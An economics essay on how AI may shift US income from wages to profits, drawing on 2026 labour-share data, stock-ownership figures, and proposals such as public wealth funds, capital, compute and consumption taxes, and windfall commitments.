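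Suppose a delivery company charges $10 a parcel and pays $6 of that in wages, and AI cuts the labour cost to $1. If its competitors can do the same, the price falls to about $5 and the saving goes to customers. If none of them can, the company keeps charging nearly $10 and the saving goes to its owners. Workers lose $5 a parcel either way, but if the price falls, they get some of it back as customers.

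Cheap AI could also help new firms compete, so the outcome probably depends on the industry. A newcomer could copy an accounting service much more easily than a network of warehouses. The OECD found a correlation between AI innovation and concentrated sales, which fits the argument but doesn't prove it.

### What American workers received in 2026

The American labour share fell to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest level in a series that began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The earlier figures below come from Phillips (2026), *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, and Crosby (2026), *A new low for American workers*.

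| Quarter | Labour share |
|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 1960 | 66.2% |
| First quarter of 2000 | 63.9% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 53.7% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52.8% |

A measure that covers the whole economy looks similar. Pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). That puts 2026 on course to be the first year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the earlier one covers only businesses outside farming.

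Most of the decline in labour's share of US income came before AI could have caused it. The share was already mostly between 54 and 57 percent from 2010 onwards. *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dates the start of the fall to 2001. GDN Online attributes the long decline to causes such as weaker unions and globalisation. Imas told Patel that some of it may come from changes in accounting, and that one analysis that used the same methods throughout found no fall.

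AI may have contributed to the latest drop in the labour share, but not necessarily by replacing workers. Corporate profits rose by $400.9 billion, or 9 percent, in the second quarter, and Crosby's figures don't show how much of that came from AI. The data-centre boom has made chipmakers and cloud companies very profitable, which lowers the labour share even if nobody loses a job. Nvidia's profit for the year to January 2026 equalled about 0.4 percent of American GDP, which is large for one company but small beside a fall of 11 percentage points since 2000. Imas told Patel in June that the data showed little sign of AI causing unemployment, apart from slightly weaker hiring of junior programmers.

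### Who owns the shares

If AI does move income from wages to profits, most of it will go to people who are already rich. Trammell and Patel give these figures for the public shares that American households held in 2023:

| Households, by wealth | Share of stocks |
|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest 50% | 1% |

If AI raised the value of these holdings by $1 trillion and each household gained in proportion to what it owns, the average gain would be about $400,000 for a household in the richest 1 percent and about $150 for one in the poorest half. These figures may understate what middle-income households own through pension funds.

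Private companies are even harder for ordinary people to invest in. Their share of American corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent, according to Trammell and Patel, who think it rose because outsiders have trouble valuing secret technology. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 opened it to small investors, but only after early backers and employees had made very large gains. Anyone with an index fund that included Alphabet or Amazon already owned a tiny part of Anthropic indirectly.

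These figures show who would benefit if AI raised profits. They aren't evidence that AI is making people more unequal, because share ownership was very unequal long before modern AI.

### Ways to share the income

Governments could tax the income from AI or acquire some of the assets that produce it. What works depends partly on whether the profit goes to one developer or is spread among companies in the supply chain.

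| Measure | What it taxes or shares | One dominant developer | Many developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public wealth fund | Company shares | Needs a large stake in that developer | Needs shares across the whole market |
| Tax on capital or profits | Wealth or its returns | One main taxpayer, with great bargaining power | Must reach chipmakers, clouds and their investors |
| Tax on compute | Use of chips | Developer and users share the cost | Chip owners pay in a shortage, users later |
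| Windfall commitment | Profit above a high threshold | Could raise huge sums if enforceable | May never apply |
| Public compute | Income from chips | Developer can bargain down the rent | Collects scarcity rent while it lasts |

A public wealth fund could buy shares and pay everyone a dividend, or give people the shares directly. Patel worries that nobody knows which companies to buy, since Anthropic might fail and an unknown robotics company might take over. A fund that owns a little of everything doesn't have to guess, though it may miss the years when a start-up grows fastest. Trammell suggested paying for the shares with a broad tax instead of seizing one famous company. Without such a tax, a fund that borrowed to buy shares at market prices would pass on to the public only the gains that investors hadn't already expected.

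Imas considers owning shares safer than relying on a basic income, because a government could threaten to stop the payments, and people without wages would have little else to live on. But shares take years to produce much income, so he expects governments to also need a quicker form of support, such as a negative income tax, which tops up low earnings.

**Taxes on capital.** Trammell and Patel favour a high, progressive tax on capital. Most countries would have to adopt it together, because investors can avoid a national tax by building their next machines elsewhere. If capital earns 5 percent a year, investors who do this need roughly a decade to have twice as much capital abroad as at home. If it earns 100 percent, they need a year at most.

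Albrecht objects that workers would pay for the tax. If savers insist on 5 percent after tax and the government takes half the return, machines have to earn 10 percent. Investors would then build fewer machines, and people who work with machines would produce and earn less. An international agreement wouldn't prevent this, because savers could spend their money instead of investing it. Mowshowitz replies that the government can give the revenue to workers. Because the harm comes through lower wages, the objection matters most while wages are still most people's main income, and least in the fully automated economy that Trammell and Patel have in mind.

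The economist Tom Holden proposed taxing consumption instead. A flat tax on spending doesn't discourage saving, and Trammell and Patel now accept that it would be more efficient in a simple automated economy. But it would leave capital, and the power that comes with owning it, as concentrated as before. Trammell and Patel also suggest taxing large inheritances, partly because people often leave money they had meant to spend. Taxes on land and natural resources wouldn't drive investment away, but they can't raise more than those resources earn, which is about 5 percent of income today.

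A tax on compute would act directly on the wage ceiling. In the invented market with a chip shortage, a tax of $1 per unit of AI work would leave the price at $4, because customers were already paying as much as they would for the available supply. Chip owners would pay the whole tax, and wages would get no extra protection. With plenty of chips and competing developers, the price would rise from $1 to $2, making AI more expensive to use in place of people. A single developer would raise its price by only 50 cents and pay the rest itself. The tax therefore protects wages best when chips are plentiful and developers compete, but it also slows the spread of useful AI.

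A developer could make a windfall commitment, a promise to give away most of its profit above some enormous amount. The promise costs little while such profits seem unlikely, so it is easier to obtain early. It would do nothing if competition kept developers' profits low and the money went to chipmakers. OpenAI's decision to replace its cap on investors' returns suggests that developers might also abandon such a promise, so a government would probably have to make it legally binding before the profits arrived.

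Restrepo suggests treating computing power like land or another natural resource and sharing the returns among everyone. A state that owned many chips would earn the most during a shortage, when developers bid against one another, and only an ordinary return once chips were plentiful. Renting chips to new developers might also keep one company from becoming dominant. If one company was already dominant, the state would have few other large customers and might have to accept a low rent.

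Most of these measures are easier for the United States than for countries with no large AI companies or data centres to tax. Such countries could still tax their own residents' consumption, or buy shares abroad through a public fund, as Norway has done for decades with its oil revenue. A country without oil revenue or savings would first have to raise the money, and shares in successful AI companies may already be expensive.
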